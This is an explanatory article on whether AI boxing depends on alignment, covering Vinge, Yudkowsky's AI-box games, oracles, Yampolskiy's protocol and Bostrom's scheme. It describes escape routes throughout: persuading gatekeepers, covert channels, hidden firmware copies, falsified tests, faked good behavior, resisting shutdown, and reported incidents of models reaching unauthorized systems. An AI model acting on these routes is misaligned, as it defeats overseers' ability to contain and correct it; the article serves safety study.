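# AI containment and alignment: whether boxing depends on alignment, and how the two combine as safety measures

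## What containment and alignment mean, and three claims about how they are related

Containment and alignment are two ways to keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system from doing serious harm. Containment, also known as boxing, limits which networks, tools, people and information the system can reach. Alignment concerns what the system tries to do with whatever it can reach. Similarly, a bank locks its vault and tries to hire honest clerks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two approaches capability control and motivation selection. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether containment is of any use without alignment.

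Much of that argument concerns machines that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence would far exceed them. But "containment" and "alignment" now also describe the precautions companies take with the AI agents they sell, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files.

### The terms

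Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, write that containment should stop a system from tampering with its surroundings without authorization and keep what researchers observe during a test trustworthy. A system on a machine with no network connection cannot reach the internet, but if it can edit its own log files, researchers cannot trust those logs. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treat boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use "confinement" for restrictions built into the machine, but "containment" also for measures that the rest of society takes. The dispute over boxing is about the narrower sense, restricting a system's access so that it cannot do serious harm, whatever its goals.

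A sandbox is a common form of containment. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes it as an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. For example, a coding agent might have one folder to edit and a program for testing its edits, but no internet access.

An output channel is any route by which a contained system's answers or actions affect people or machines outside. Examples include text on an operator's screen and a file that a colleague opens the next day. Some channels are unintended. Babcock and colleagues mention a system that adjusts its computation so that the hardware emits radio signals, and images that hide messages or exploit flaws in the software that processes them.

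Alignment is harder to define. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2022, revised 2026) calls a system aligned if its motivations are the ones its designers intended. He is writing about hypothetical AGI that works somewhat like a human brain, and he leaves open which motivations the designers should choose. They might want a system that does whatever its supervisor wants at the moment, or one that shares the values of humanity as a whole. Even a system that only wants to design a better solar cell counts as aligned if its designers intended that.

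*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines alignment more narrowly, as an AI trying to do what its operator wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator prefers them to oranges is still aligned. Learning the operator's real preference would make the assistant better at its work but no more aligned. Christiano also says that putting an AI in a very secure box is not alignment, because boxing is a way to cope with a difference between the AI's preferences and the operator's, while alignment avoids that difference. He concedes that the definition is imprecise, since there is no settled account of what "trying" means for a machine.

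A misaligned system need not be hostile. Byrnes cites a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. Its makers wanted it to follow the course, but it ended up spinning in circles to collect points. That failure was obvious, but others would be harder to see. A penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying can produce the same training record, and a system that learned only to avoid getting caught would look honest for as long as its overseers could detect its lies. Good behavior under observation is therefore weak evidence of alignment.

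An instrumental goal, the last term, is something a system seeks because it helps with almost any final goal. Byrnes gives the human example of an old, sick novelist who is determined to stay alive so that she can finish her book. An AGI that wants to cure cancer has similar reasons to avoid shutdown, gain money and influence, and copy itself. Babcock and colleagues infer that a system that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested, and to control the test environment. If it guesses that there is a world outside, it will probably also want to influence that world and look for security holes that would let it do so.

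Containment and goals are connected here because a system can develop a reason to escape even if nobody gave it one. Byrnes thinks only some motivations lead to this, namely preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead, when resources gathered now have had time to be useful. He doubts that a system without such preferences would get much done.

### Safety is about what a system does

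Byrnes separates alignment from safety. He calls a system safe if its actual behavior does not lead to what its own designers would consider a catastrophic accident, regardless of what the system was trying to do. He accepts the odd consequence that someone who deliberately uses an obedient AI to kill people has not caused a failure of AI safety. People talk about the safety of nuclear weapons in the same way, leaving out their authorized use. Boxing is an attempt to get safety without alignment. Since a system may be aligned or misaligned, and contained or not, there are four cases.

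An aligned system outside any box can still do great damage by mistake. For example, it might give a team the fusion power plant design they wanted without anyone thinking to ask whether the design also makes nuclear weapons easier to build. Christiano notes that an aligned system could also build a misaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that an AGI would not need a container if it had correctly learned human values and helped its creators find and fix its bugs, but that developers are very unlikely to get this right on the first try.

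Boxing an aligned system can limit the damage from some of these accidents. An agent that misreads an instruction to tidy up can delete only the files in its sandbox. But the box doesn't stop the fusion design, which leaves through the output channel like any other answer. The restriction also makes the system less useful. A well-meaning agent may also leave its box. O'Rahilly and Kaviani give agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help, and they count reaching outside separately from misaligned use of what the agent finds there. After agents left their test environments in the summer of 2026, observers disagreed about, among other things, whether reaching outside is already a sign of misalignment.

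Boxes exist to contain misaligned systems. If the box holds, the system harms nobody. The box can fail through a software flaw, a person whom the system persuades to help it, or an answer that looks fine but does harm when someone acts on it. Babcock and colleagues also expect an unsafe AGI to have a motive to falsify its tests and to leave dormant copies of itself in the firmware of devices. A box that keeps such a system off the internet may therefore still leave its developers mistakenly believing that it is aligned.

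If a system is misaligned and not boxed, only its limited ability prevents harm. That is often enough. The boat on fire hurt no one, and its developers could switch the program off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop. He expects it to work for a good while and then fail badly, when some system becomes good enough at planning to treat the off switch as an obstacle to get around.

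Barrett and Baum built this logic into a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must combine to produce an accident. In their tree a superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if containment fails and its actions are also unsafe. Either barrier is enough if it holds. They put no numbers on the tree, but with its other conditions taken as given the relation is a simple product. Write U for "the system's goals are unsafe" (close to "misaligned", unless the designers wanted something harmful) and F for "containment fails". Then:

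P(catastrophe) = P(U) × P(F | U)

The second factor is the chance that containment fails given that the system's goals are unsafe. If developers produce an unsafe system one time in ten, and their boxes fail against such systems one time in ten, the risk is one in a hundred. If every unsafe system gets out, the risk is one in ten, the same as without a box. Most of the dispute about boxing is over how large this second factor is for very capable systems and how much it depends on which unsafe goals the system has.

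### Why a box needs an opening

Byrnes thinks people could build a leakproof box if they really tried. To illustrate the problem with such a box, he describes running a program that may be superintelligent and may be misaligned on a supercomputer inside a sealed box at the bottom of the ocean. After a fixed time, the operators would cut the power, haul up the box, burn it unopened with everything inside, and shoot the ashes into the sun.

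A box with no output channel would be safe but useless, because people build AI systems to get something out of them. A useful box therefore has an output channel, and people intend to act on what comes through it. In the obvious arrangement, a person at a terminal asks for a blueprint, looks it over, and builds the design if it seems all right. Containment can then fail through that person, whose actions carry the system's output into the outside world.

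Developers can limit how much a contained system is able to communicate. Babcock and colleagues discuss a proposal to let the system answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. Ten questions with four options each allow 4¹⁰ possible replies, a little over a million, or 20 bits of information, which leaves very little room to talk a guard into anything. They call the limit effective but say that it would severely hamper the system's usefulness and make it much harder to develop and study. Even a single "yes" can do enormous harm if the question was whether to switch on an untested machine. The danger depends on how much the people outside risk by acting on the answer, and whether they can check it some other way.

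### Three claims

The strong claim is that a box holds a system far more capable than the people guarding it only if that system is already aligned, so boxing adds nothing to alignment. In the notation above, P(F | U) approaches 1 as the gap in capability grows. A proof that no containment method can work for every possible system would support this claim if it covered the kinds of boxes people would actually build. So would a series of tests in which more capable models kept escaping from better boxes. The most direct evidence against the claim would be a misaligned system, far more capable than its guards, that did useful work for a long time and harmed nobody. No developer has reported such a case, so the available evidence comes from weaker proxies and must be extrapolated.

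The strong claim is false if taken literally, because the box at the bottom of the ocean holds its occupant whatever the occupant wants. Its defenders must therefore mean only useful boxes. They also need a separate argument that containment "adds nothing", since a sandbox could still stop an aligned agent from deleting the wrong files.

The weak claim is that every useful box relies on some property of the system's goals, but not on full alignment. The property might be that the system has no preferences about what happens months from now, which according to Byrnes would remove much of its reason to escape. The claim gains support each time engineers list the assumptions behind a working design and find one about what the system wants. One useful box with a sound safety argument that held for any goals would refute it. A candidate might be a system that is allowed to output only mathematical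 proofs, which a small trusted program checks before reporting "valid" or "invalid" to the people outside. The claim is testable only if the property is named in advance, since almost anything can count as "some property" after the fact.

The reverse claim is that developers cannot safely build or check alignment unless they contain the system first. Babcock and colleagues describe the difficulty as circular, because the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. Harm to outsiders during a test is evidence for the reverse claim, and some exists. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described four incidents in which those models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems, three of them during cybersecurity evaluations. A way to establish alignment without running the system, from its design or by inspecting its internals, would be evidence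 against the claim. A long record of developers testing capable models without containment and without harm would also count against it, but less decisively, because the next model might be the first able to do damage.

The weak and reverse claims are easy to hold together, but the strong and reverse claims are harder to reconcile. If a box works only on systems that are already aligned, and alignment needs a box first, then developers cannot safely start with a very capable system. They would have to start with one too weak to break the box and finish aligning it before it grows strong enough to do so. Byrnes describes a similar transition within a single training run. Early on, the system's motives are unreliable, but it is too incompetent to interfere with its own training. Later it could interfere, and its developers hope that by then it no longer wants to. He calls this transition terrifying.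 It is safe only if the new motives arrive before the new abilities, and the developers would have to judge the motives from behavior that a misaligned system has reason to fake.

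## 1993 to 2009: the argument that boxing is either ineffective or unnecessary

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave an early version of the strong claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In this essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, also expected such machines soon, but he thought people could restrict them with rules or physical barriers and then safely examine and use their results. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

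### A prisoner who gives advice

Vinge asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. At that ratio, a year in the house takes about 32 seconds outside, so a master who spends one minute reading an answer gives the prisoner almost two years to prepare the next one. Vinge guessed that a mind that fast would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside is more than 57,000 years in the house.

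Nobody in this story picks a lock. The masters open the door themselves, by acting on advice whose consequences they haven't understood.

Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight, and he expected a truly superhuman mind to differ from a human one in more than speed. His prisoner, who only thinks faster than his masters, is therefore a mild case of superintelligence. But the prisoner learns about them only through the data link, and extra thinking time cannot fully make up for missing facts, so how soon he gets out depends partly on what they tell him.

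The story also leaves readers to supply the prisoner's motive, and they would naturally want to leave the house themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and became a prominent critic of boxing, warns against this kind of reasoning in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He argues that rebellion comes naturally only to evolved creatures like humans, whose ancestors competed for rank in a tribe. But one of his examples shows how an AI could oppose a restriction without resenting anyone. In the example, an AI that controls a city's traffic needs 512 gigabytes of memory to model congestion. If somebody who hates the AI removes a gigabyte, the AI will register a conflict with one of its subgoals, even if it has no concept of an attack. A box that keeps useful traffic data from the AI would conflict with its subgoals in the same way. Vinge's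 prisoner could therefore have a reason to leave without a human love of freedom, if something outside the house would help him achieve his goal.

Vinge counted rules built into the machine's mind as a second form of confinement, although such rules are closer to alignment. He objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, so competitors would favor the more dangerous kind. The same objection applies to boxes, which also make a system less useful, and competition could lead developers to open them before any system had broken out.

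### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested one step in the case against boxing, the claim that an AI could persuade a person to let it out. *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a mailing-list message, describes the exchanges that led to the test. People kept telling him that developers could build an AI and keep it boxed until it convinced them that it was friendly. He answered that the AI could manipulate the people around it even if every digital and physical precaution held. When they said they couldn't imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to convince them against their will, he offered to play the AI himself.

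The two players talk in a private text chat. The gatekeeper may decide in advance never to give in, but must listen for at least two hours. The AI player can continue after that if the gatekeeper is willing, and wins only if the gatekeeper announces that he has let the AI out. The gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules. Afterwards both players may reveal the result but not the conversation.

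Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, and promised to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in. Both let him out. Yudkowsky told the list that the game with McFadzean took around four hours. Other people then offered him thousands of dollars, and he played three more games for larger sums, after checking that his opponents could afford to lose. He won one, lost the next two and stopped, saying he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

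Other players also had mixed results. Justin Corwin ran 26 similar games, according to *AI boxing containment*, a reference page on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and rationality. Corwin approached his gatekeepers and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him. Both men won many of their games, but not all. Tuxedage, a later player, won a game and then lost two that he played for money.

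These games are good evidence against the claim that prompted them, because even a single release shows that someone can be sure no conversation would persuade them and be wrong. It is less clear how sure the gatekeepers were. Hal Finney, another member of the list, asked what they had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He suggested that outsiders question each gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm the commitment was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would propose it for the next game.

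The games provide much less evidence about how often gatekeepers would give in. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, three releases would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 95 percent for the true rate. They had volunteered, so the sample was far from random. The gatekeeper in the third game later wrote that he had started out curious about the methods and intending not to care about the money. He thought Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a real reason to win, and he continued to support the use of boxes.

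The results are harder to interpret because Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret. He didn't want people to read one and decide that it wouldn't have convinced them. That worry is reasonable, because readers who already know the outcome are poor judges of how they would have acted. But without transcripts, nobody else can check how seriously the gatekeepers took their role, or whether the same approach would work on a trained operator.

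A real box would differ from the game in some ways that favor the AI and others that favor the guards. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky, could study its guards for months, and might have something valuable to offer them. The guards would have much more to lose than $20 and could consult one another. Yudkowsky said that it would also have been a fair answer if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance. But that answer would have been weak, because a person's failure to talk his way out tells us little about what a far more capable system could do. When a person does succeed, it suggests that an AI would not need to be enormously more capable than its guards to get out.

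*Import AI 414*, an issue of Clark's newsletter on AI research, describes a newer controlled experiment in which language models, particularly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were better than humans at leading people toward correct or false answers. That model dates from 2024, and later ones may be more persuasive. But someone answering a question has usually not resolved in advance to resist persuasion, as a gatekeeper has, so the result only partly applies to gatekeepers.

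Yudkowsky used his games to argue against proposals for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory. He called them moot if one could clearly demonstrate that the humans cannot keep the AI in. Five games do not demonstrate that, and they gave one person the sole power to release the AI. A laboratory could also require the consent of a second person who never reads the system's messages. The system would then have to persuade that person through a colleague, which would be harder, though not impossible.

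### The argument and its premises

Vinge's prisoner and Yudkowsky's games both support one side of a dilemma. Critics of boxing often put the whole argument in a sentence or two, but it has several premises:

1. A useful box has an output channel, and people act on what comes through it.
2. A misaligned system that is far more capable than those people will find a way to do serious harm through the channel.
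3. An aligned system will not do serious harm, with or without a box.
4. Every system is either aligned or misaligned.

A box around a far more capable system is therefore either ineffective or unnecessary. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, as the box at the bottom of the ocean showed, but it covers very different channels. Suppose the operators only ask for the prime factors of large numbers. Each number has just one set of prime factors, so the system cannot hide its own plans in a correct answer, and the operators can catch a wrong one by multiplying. The system could still refuse to answer or choose when to answer, and the operators could still do something foolish with the factors. A system that writes software or advises a government has far more room to work its own plans into its answers. The argument is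 much stronger for such systems, which are also the ones people most want to build.

Premise 2 assumes that a harmful use of the channel exists, that the system can find it, and that the system will want to use the channel that way. A narrow enough channel may have no harmful use. If one exists, whether the system can find it depends on how capable the system is compared with the people guarding it. If it thinks a million times faster than they do, it seems prudent to assume that it can. But if it is only about as capable as they are, the guards have several advantages. They can read everything it writes, stop it, and restart it from a saved copy that remembers nothing, while the system has to plan an escape from a place it cannot see out of and may get only one attempt. Research in the 2020s on containing systems near human level starts from advantages like these.

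A proof that premise 2 holds whatever the size of the gap would help critics of boxing, and the later proof of undecidability is sometimes taken for one. Without such a proof, the premise rests on judgments about how large the gap will be and what motives the system will have. Some misaligned systems might care only about things they can already reach inside the box.

Premise 3 does not account for honest mistakes, such as misreading an instruction to tidy up, or for hardware faults. Yudkowsky himself gave the example in 2001 of radiation flipping a single bit in a computer's memory, which might turn a friendly AI into one that the original would have regarded as unfriendly. He thought a friendly AI should therefore agree that safeguards are necessary and help its programmers build them. If he was right, some barriers are useful even when a system is aligned.

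Developers will also be unsure whether their system is aligned. If premises 2 and 3 held without exception, this wouldn't affect the case for a box, because a box would do nothing for either kind of system. But the uncertainty matters a great deal if premise 2 has exceptions. In the earlier example, one system in ten has unsafe goals. A box that held only three in ten of those would still cut the risk from 10 percent to 7. Developers who skip the box because they believe the system is aligned forgo that reduction, and their belief may be wrong. They may also be wrong about the gap in capability, especially if the system has a motive to hide what it can do.

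Premise 4 is true by definition, but misaligned systems vary widely. One might spend all its effort on escaping. Another might put slightly too much weight on finishing its tasks, so that it would use an obvious way out but never search for a hidden one. An ordinary barrier could be enough to contain the second system, even if it is very capable. This is close to the weak claim.

The argument remains valid only as a warning that developers who trust a box may switch on a system they would otherwise have thought too dangerous. If the box stops half of all unsafe systems but leads developers to accept systems that are twice as likely to be unsafe, they are no safer than before. So a box that works only some of the time can be useless or even harmful. This depends on how developers behave, and they could avoid it by running only systems they would have run without a box.

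### Whether the same reasoning defeats alignment

Critics of boxing say that a system smarter than its guards will think of escapes that they have not thought of. One objection is that this reasoning should also count against alignment, because a system unlike anything people have built before may be misaligned in ways its designers have not thought of. If limited foresight makes containment hopeless, it is not clear why anyone should expect alignment to succeed.

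The usual reply is that a misaligned system in a box works against the box, while an aligned system does not work against its own alignment. Both boxing and alignment can fail because of flaws their builders overlooked, but a misaligned system looks for the flaws in its box, as a burglar looks for the weak point of a safe, and a more capable system finds them sooner. Greater capability gives an aligned system no new reason to change its goals. If anything, it has a reason to protect them, because with different goals it would do less of what it now wants to do.

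*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay that responds partly to Yudkowsky, compares AIs with strange motivations to image classifiers. Classifiers don't see as people do, and someone can deliberately alter a picture so that they mislabel it when no person would, but they can still be reliable enough for ordinary use. The essay suggests that AIs with strange motivations might similarly be safe enough, though it also calls relying on such motivations in smarter-than-human systems extremely dangerous. A flaw that is tolerable in ordinary use can be fatal once something searches for it, so a box must be built to a higher standard when the AI inside is trying to escape.

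The reply identifies a real difference, but it applies to a system that is already aligned and doesn't address how hard it is to produce one. During training, the system may be misaligned and capable enough to fake good behavior, in which case it would work against the developers whether they are building a box or correcting its goals.

The other weakness is that a system can exploit flaws in its own goals without trying to. In Yudkowsky's example, a traffic controller whose only goal is traffic flow might start running over pedestrians to raise speeds, although it has no goal of harming them. The more plans a system can consider, the more likely its top-rated plan is one its designers would have forbidden. Greater capability therefore makes small errors in a system's goals more dangerous, much as it does small gaps in a box.

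On balance, the reply shows that containment and alignment are not equally hopeless. If designers get a system's goals right, those goals should keep protecting people as the system becomes more capable, and no useful box offers that. This is a reason to put alignment first for systems far beyond human ability, but not to leave out the box, because the designers may have got the goals slightly wrong without knowing it.

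### Barriers as a second line

Yudkowsky later turned this preference into a design rule in *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry on Arbital, an online reference work where he set out many of his ideas on alignment. The entry states that an AGI should be designed so that it and its human operators never come into conflict. Under this rule, if an AI has an off switch, its designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. If the AI isn't ready for the internet, they should first try to build one that would do nothing online even if it got access.

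In this argument, an AI is a search through possible strategies. Developers who rely mainly on cutting the network cable are running a search for ways to reach the internet and hoping it finds nothing. To be confident, they would have to rule out every strategy the search might consider, including odd ones such as radio signals from the computer's hardware. A list that looked complete would prove little, because it could include only strategies that people can think of. Even if the search finds nothing, the developers have wasted computing power on looking for ways to defeat their own precautions.

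Yudkowsky had held a similar view in 2001, when he criticized people who add safeguard after safeguard against things that could happen only long after an AI had started to go wrong. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. The Arbital entry is more explicit about the value of barriers, which it compares to the concrete containment shell of a nuclear power plant. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but they would not plan a meltdown because they expect the shell to hold. By the same reasoning, developers should design the AI as though it might suddenly get internet access, but still keep it off the internet. If it tries to escape, they should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions was false.

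This position is better than the dilemma because it still puts alignment first without concluding that a box adds nothing. A barrier that stops an unexpected escape attempt limits the damage, and developers who notice the attempt also learn that something is wrong with the system's goals.

Nobody knew how to follow the rule in full, and Arbital calls that a major open problem. An AI whose task is to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off. If its designers make it value having a shutdown button, it will want nobody to press the button. If they make it want people to press the button whenever they wish to, it will want people not to wish to press it. If they make it want to shut down once someone has pressed the button, it may build a second agent to get the coffee. They could also try to stop it from thinking about the button, but the button is part of the world, and a system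 that is good at explaining what it observes will tend to discover it.

Until someone solves this problem, developers who cannot tell whether a system is searching for ways around them can either refuse to run it, as a strict reading of the principle implies, or run it behind a barrier meant only as a fallback. Developers who train neural networks face this choice constantly, because they do not write the network's goals by hand and usually have to run it to find out how it behaves.

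## 2010 to 2014: oracles, leakproof boxes and the ranking of alignment above containment

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued for running early AI systems behind a barrier so that people could learn what they were like. His article brought the dispute over boxing into academic philosophy, and a symposium on the article drew 26 contributions. Over the next four years, several academics worked out in more detail how to contain an AI. They mostly concluded that containment was useful but could not replace alignment.

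### A virtual world with nothing leaking out

Chalmers was writing about an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI designs a more capable successor until one is a superintelligence. He divided the possible precautions into internal constraints, which concern an AI's design and above all its values, and external constraints, which concern its relations with people. This is close to the division between alignment and containment, but he also counted limits on an AI's abilities as internal, such as building an AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own.

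He thought designers' control over an AI's values would depend on how they made it. If they program it directly, they can write its utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the system should prefer them. If it learns, they control only the starting point, the learning process and the rewards. He found evolution particularly worrying, because systems that evolved by reproducing themselves are unlikely to defer to another species. Yet he expected AI to be made this way. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave before the article appeared, quotes him as saying that simulated evolution was "where my money is".

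This helps explain why he also wanted a barrier. Even designers who had aimed for benign values would want to verify the result before giving the system free access to the world. This argument is an early form of the reverse claim. He suggested creating the first systems in a virtual world, where people could watch them act freely without affecting ours. He called the ideal version the leakproof singularity, in which the laws of the virtual world would allow no action that led out of it.

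Chalmers then argued that nobody could achieve this ideal. An AI that had no effect on people would be pointless, so people must at least observe it, and observing it lets some information out. The people watching could also release the AI, and a superintelligence that could talk to them would work out how to persuade them. Forbidding conversation would not be enough, because a system with access to human texts could learn human psychology from them and behave in whatever way would get it released. Designers must therefore also stop information about themselves from leaking in. They cannot fully do so, because the quirks of the virtual world they designed are evidence about them. Even without such evidence, the AI could act on the mere possibility that it had designers. Chalmers concluded of a superintelligence in a virtual world that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will".

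Some of these steps are much stronger than others. Observation leaks information by definition, but a light that shows only whether a program has finished leaks almost nothing, and it is hard to see how an AI could use it to talk its way out. The argument depends mainly on the steps about psychology, which require a system that has learned a good deal about people. Today's language models have learned this before anyone puts them in a sandbox, because developers train them on huge collections of human text. The conclusion also depends on the AI wanting to escape.

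Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when the systems would be weaker. If developers disliked what they found, they could leave a system in isolation, run its simulation more slowly and work on different systems in other virtual worlds. They might not be free to switch it off, because he thought that switching off conscious systems would be a form of genocide. If they liked what they found, they could open the box in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving the system a body and access to its own code.

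In one design, the AIs' minds would run as separate processes outside the simulated physics. An AI that examined its own body would find no brain, and Chalmers expected it to conclude that minds are not physical. The design would also make it harder for the AI to improve itself. That would help the developers, because a virtual world full of self-improving systems might eventually produce a superintelligence, which no virtual world could hold.

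Elsewhere in the article he suggested giving the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors. This internal constraint would make the external one more workable, since the boxed systems would not build successors too capable for the box to hold. A system with only this value right would still be far from aligned, but the box might hold for much longer. The proposal therefore fits the weak claim better than the strong one.

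How long such a period could last depends on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers and Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. If he is right, developers may have years to study systems that a box can still contain. But a large gap in capability could also open slowly, and Chalmers's argument about superintelligence would then still apply.

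### Oracles

Chalmers thought an AI that only answers questions might be a useful first step but not a lasting solution, because somebody would eventually build autonomous ones. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied oracles in detail. An oracle is a contained system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They examined ways to limit what an oracle can do and ways to shape its goals, and found difficulties with both.

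The effectiveness of some containment measures depends on the oracle's goals. For example, operators might erase the oracle's memory after every question so that it cannot pursue a plan across many conversations. This works well if the oracle's goals concern only the current question. If they concern the state of the world next year, each fresh copy has the same goals as the last one and may arrive at the same plan without remembering it.

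Operators could also ask several oracles the same question and trust an answer only if they all agree. But oracles that share a goal may tell the same lie without communicating, so this check works only if the oracles' goals give them no common reason to lie. Operators could also keep an oracle unsure whether it is in a simulation, hoping it will behave well in case somebody is watching, but this would influence only an oracle that cares what the watchers might do.

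Physical isolation depends least on the oracle's goals, because a thick enough wall stops a hostile oracle as well as a friendly one. But the oracle's answers still reach the operators, and for those answers to be safe, the oracle must aim to answer accurately and have no other aim that could distort what it tells them.

Even that aim may give an oracle a reason to leave its box, according to an argument outlined in *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum. Few of the many beliefs an oracle could hold are correct, so it needs a process to select the correct ones, and that process has correct beliefs as its goal. An oracle with this goal could benefit from more computers and better instruments, most of which are outside the box.

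The argument shows that an oracle must select among possible answers, but not that it will make plans to get more computers. A chess program doesn't plan to buy a faster processor, because it considers only moves. An oracle would be similarly safe if it searched only among answers and judged them only by their accuracy, not by what people would do after reading them. These are conditions on what the oracle is trying to do. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers designed reward schemes intended to meet them.

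Oracles can also do harm through the people who use them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper, lists traps, social engineering and dependence on the oracle's answers. Dependence, unlike the other two, requires no bad intentions. An oracle that was right about everything for ten years could leave a government unable to make decisions without it.

The paper nevertheless calls oracles strictly safer than general AIs. This seems right if we compare the same system inside and outside a box, because the box removes some of the system's options and adds none. But building oracles may not make people safer, since they might trust an oracle with decisions they would never hand to an unconfined machine.

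### Yampolskiy's protocol and its cost

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who later worked on containment with Babcock, responded to Chalmers in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). He tried to define the confinement problem precisely and proposed a protocol that would let people benefit from a superintelligence while delaying its harmful effects. The protocol combines several restrictions, each of which makes the system less useful.

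The first restriction is hardware isolation, which has to block unintended output channels, known as covert channels. *The AI containment problem*, a later essay by Yampolskiy, gives the example of an AI that uses its processor's cooling fan to send signals in Morse code. A machine this isolated cannot consult live data or operate equipment, so it is useless for running a factory or responding to an emergency.

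Yampolskiy also wanted to keep people away from the AI. All supervision and maintenance would go through unintelligent programs that have no option to release it. He dismissed Yudkowsky's AI-box games as unscientific, but this rule would block the persuasion that won them, since a simple program cannot feel sympathy for an AI. The AI might still find a bug that causes a program to release it by accident. Researchers would also lose the chance to talk to the system, which is one of the easiest ways to study it.

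He also ruled out open-ended questions, because a long answer gives the AI room to manipulate its readers. People would therefore get no explanations, blueprints or computer programs, which are much of what they would want from a superintelligence. They could ask only what he called safe questions, which people could answer without the AI. The possible answers had to be equally likely to be right, and a group of experts could check each question before anyone asked it.

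His example is a scientist who has two candidate cures for cancer and thinks them about equally likely to work. Each takes three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI only which one to try first, so the reply is a single bit. If just one of the cures works, the scientist has it after three years with a truthful reply, after six with a false one, and after four and a half on average by tossing a coin. The AI's answer can therefore shorten or lengthen the wait by at most a year and a half compared with the coin. This bound holds whatever the AI's goals, and would hold even if the AI had every detail of the protocol.

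Such a box comes close to refuting the weak claim, because its safety doesn't depend on the system's goals. Its usefulness still depends on them, since an AI that wants the scientist to fail will name the wrong cure. The bound also covers only one question at a time. If a laboratory used the protocol to choose among hundreds of projects, an AI could consistently favor the ones that led to more powerful computers, even though each reply would look harmless on its own.

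It is also unclear how often people would have a suitable question, since they must already know the options, be able to test each one, and have no reason to prefer either. A laboratory that could ask its superintelligence only such questions would be under strong pressure to relax the rules gradually, and the AI could increase that pressure just by answering correctly.

Yampolskiy thought secure long-term confinement unlikely and hoped his protocol would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. Yampolskiy and Fox go further in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2014). They argue that it is misguided to try to limit an AI's harmful effects by constraining its behavior, and they propose building systems that maximize what humans value. On this view, confinement can at most give researchers time to build such systems.

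### Bostrom's two classes of method

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) organized these ideas into the scheme that later authors most often use. Its two classes are capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Each class has four methods, and the last column below gives the main condition that each method must meet.

| Method | How it works | What it depends on |
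|---|---|---|
| *Capability control* | | |
| Boxing | Isolates the system and limits the information that goes in and out | The system cannot defeat the barrier or influence the people outside |
| Incentives | Makes cooperation pay, for example through rewards that people control | The system wants something that people can give or withhold |
| Stunting | Limits the system's speed, memory or data | The system cannot remove the limits or do harm within them |
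| Tripwires | Test for dangerous activity and shut the system down if they detect it | The system does not know how to avoid setting them off |
| *Motivation selection* | | |
| Direct specification | Gives the system explicit rules or an explicit goal | The wording captures what the designers meant |
| Domesticity | Gives the system narrow ambitions | The designers can define "narrow" correctly |
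| Indirect normativity | Gives the system a way to work out what it should value | The procedure leads to acceptable values |
| Augmentation | Starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, and makes it more capable | The motives survive the change |

Bostrom counts incentives as capability control, but they work only on a system with suitable goals. People cannot reward an AI that wants nothing they have. If it does want the reward, it may seize the supply. His two classes therefore don't divide methods by whether they depend on the system's goals.

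He thought capability control could be at best a temporary and auxiliary measure. One reason is that a superintelligence might defeat it. Another is that people will eventually want more from the system than a box allows, and unless they plan to keep it locked up forever, they will have to solve the problem of its motives. Chalmers's plan for opening the box in stages makes this necessary too, because it ends with a system that has access to our world and its own code, and from then on only the system's values protect people. Containment also protects people only from the systems inside it, so a careful laboratory's box does not protect them from a superintelligence built by a careless rival.

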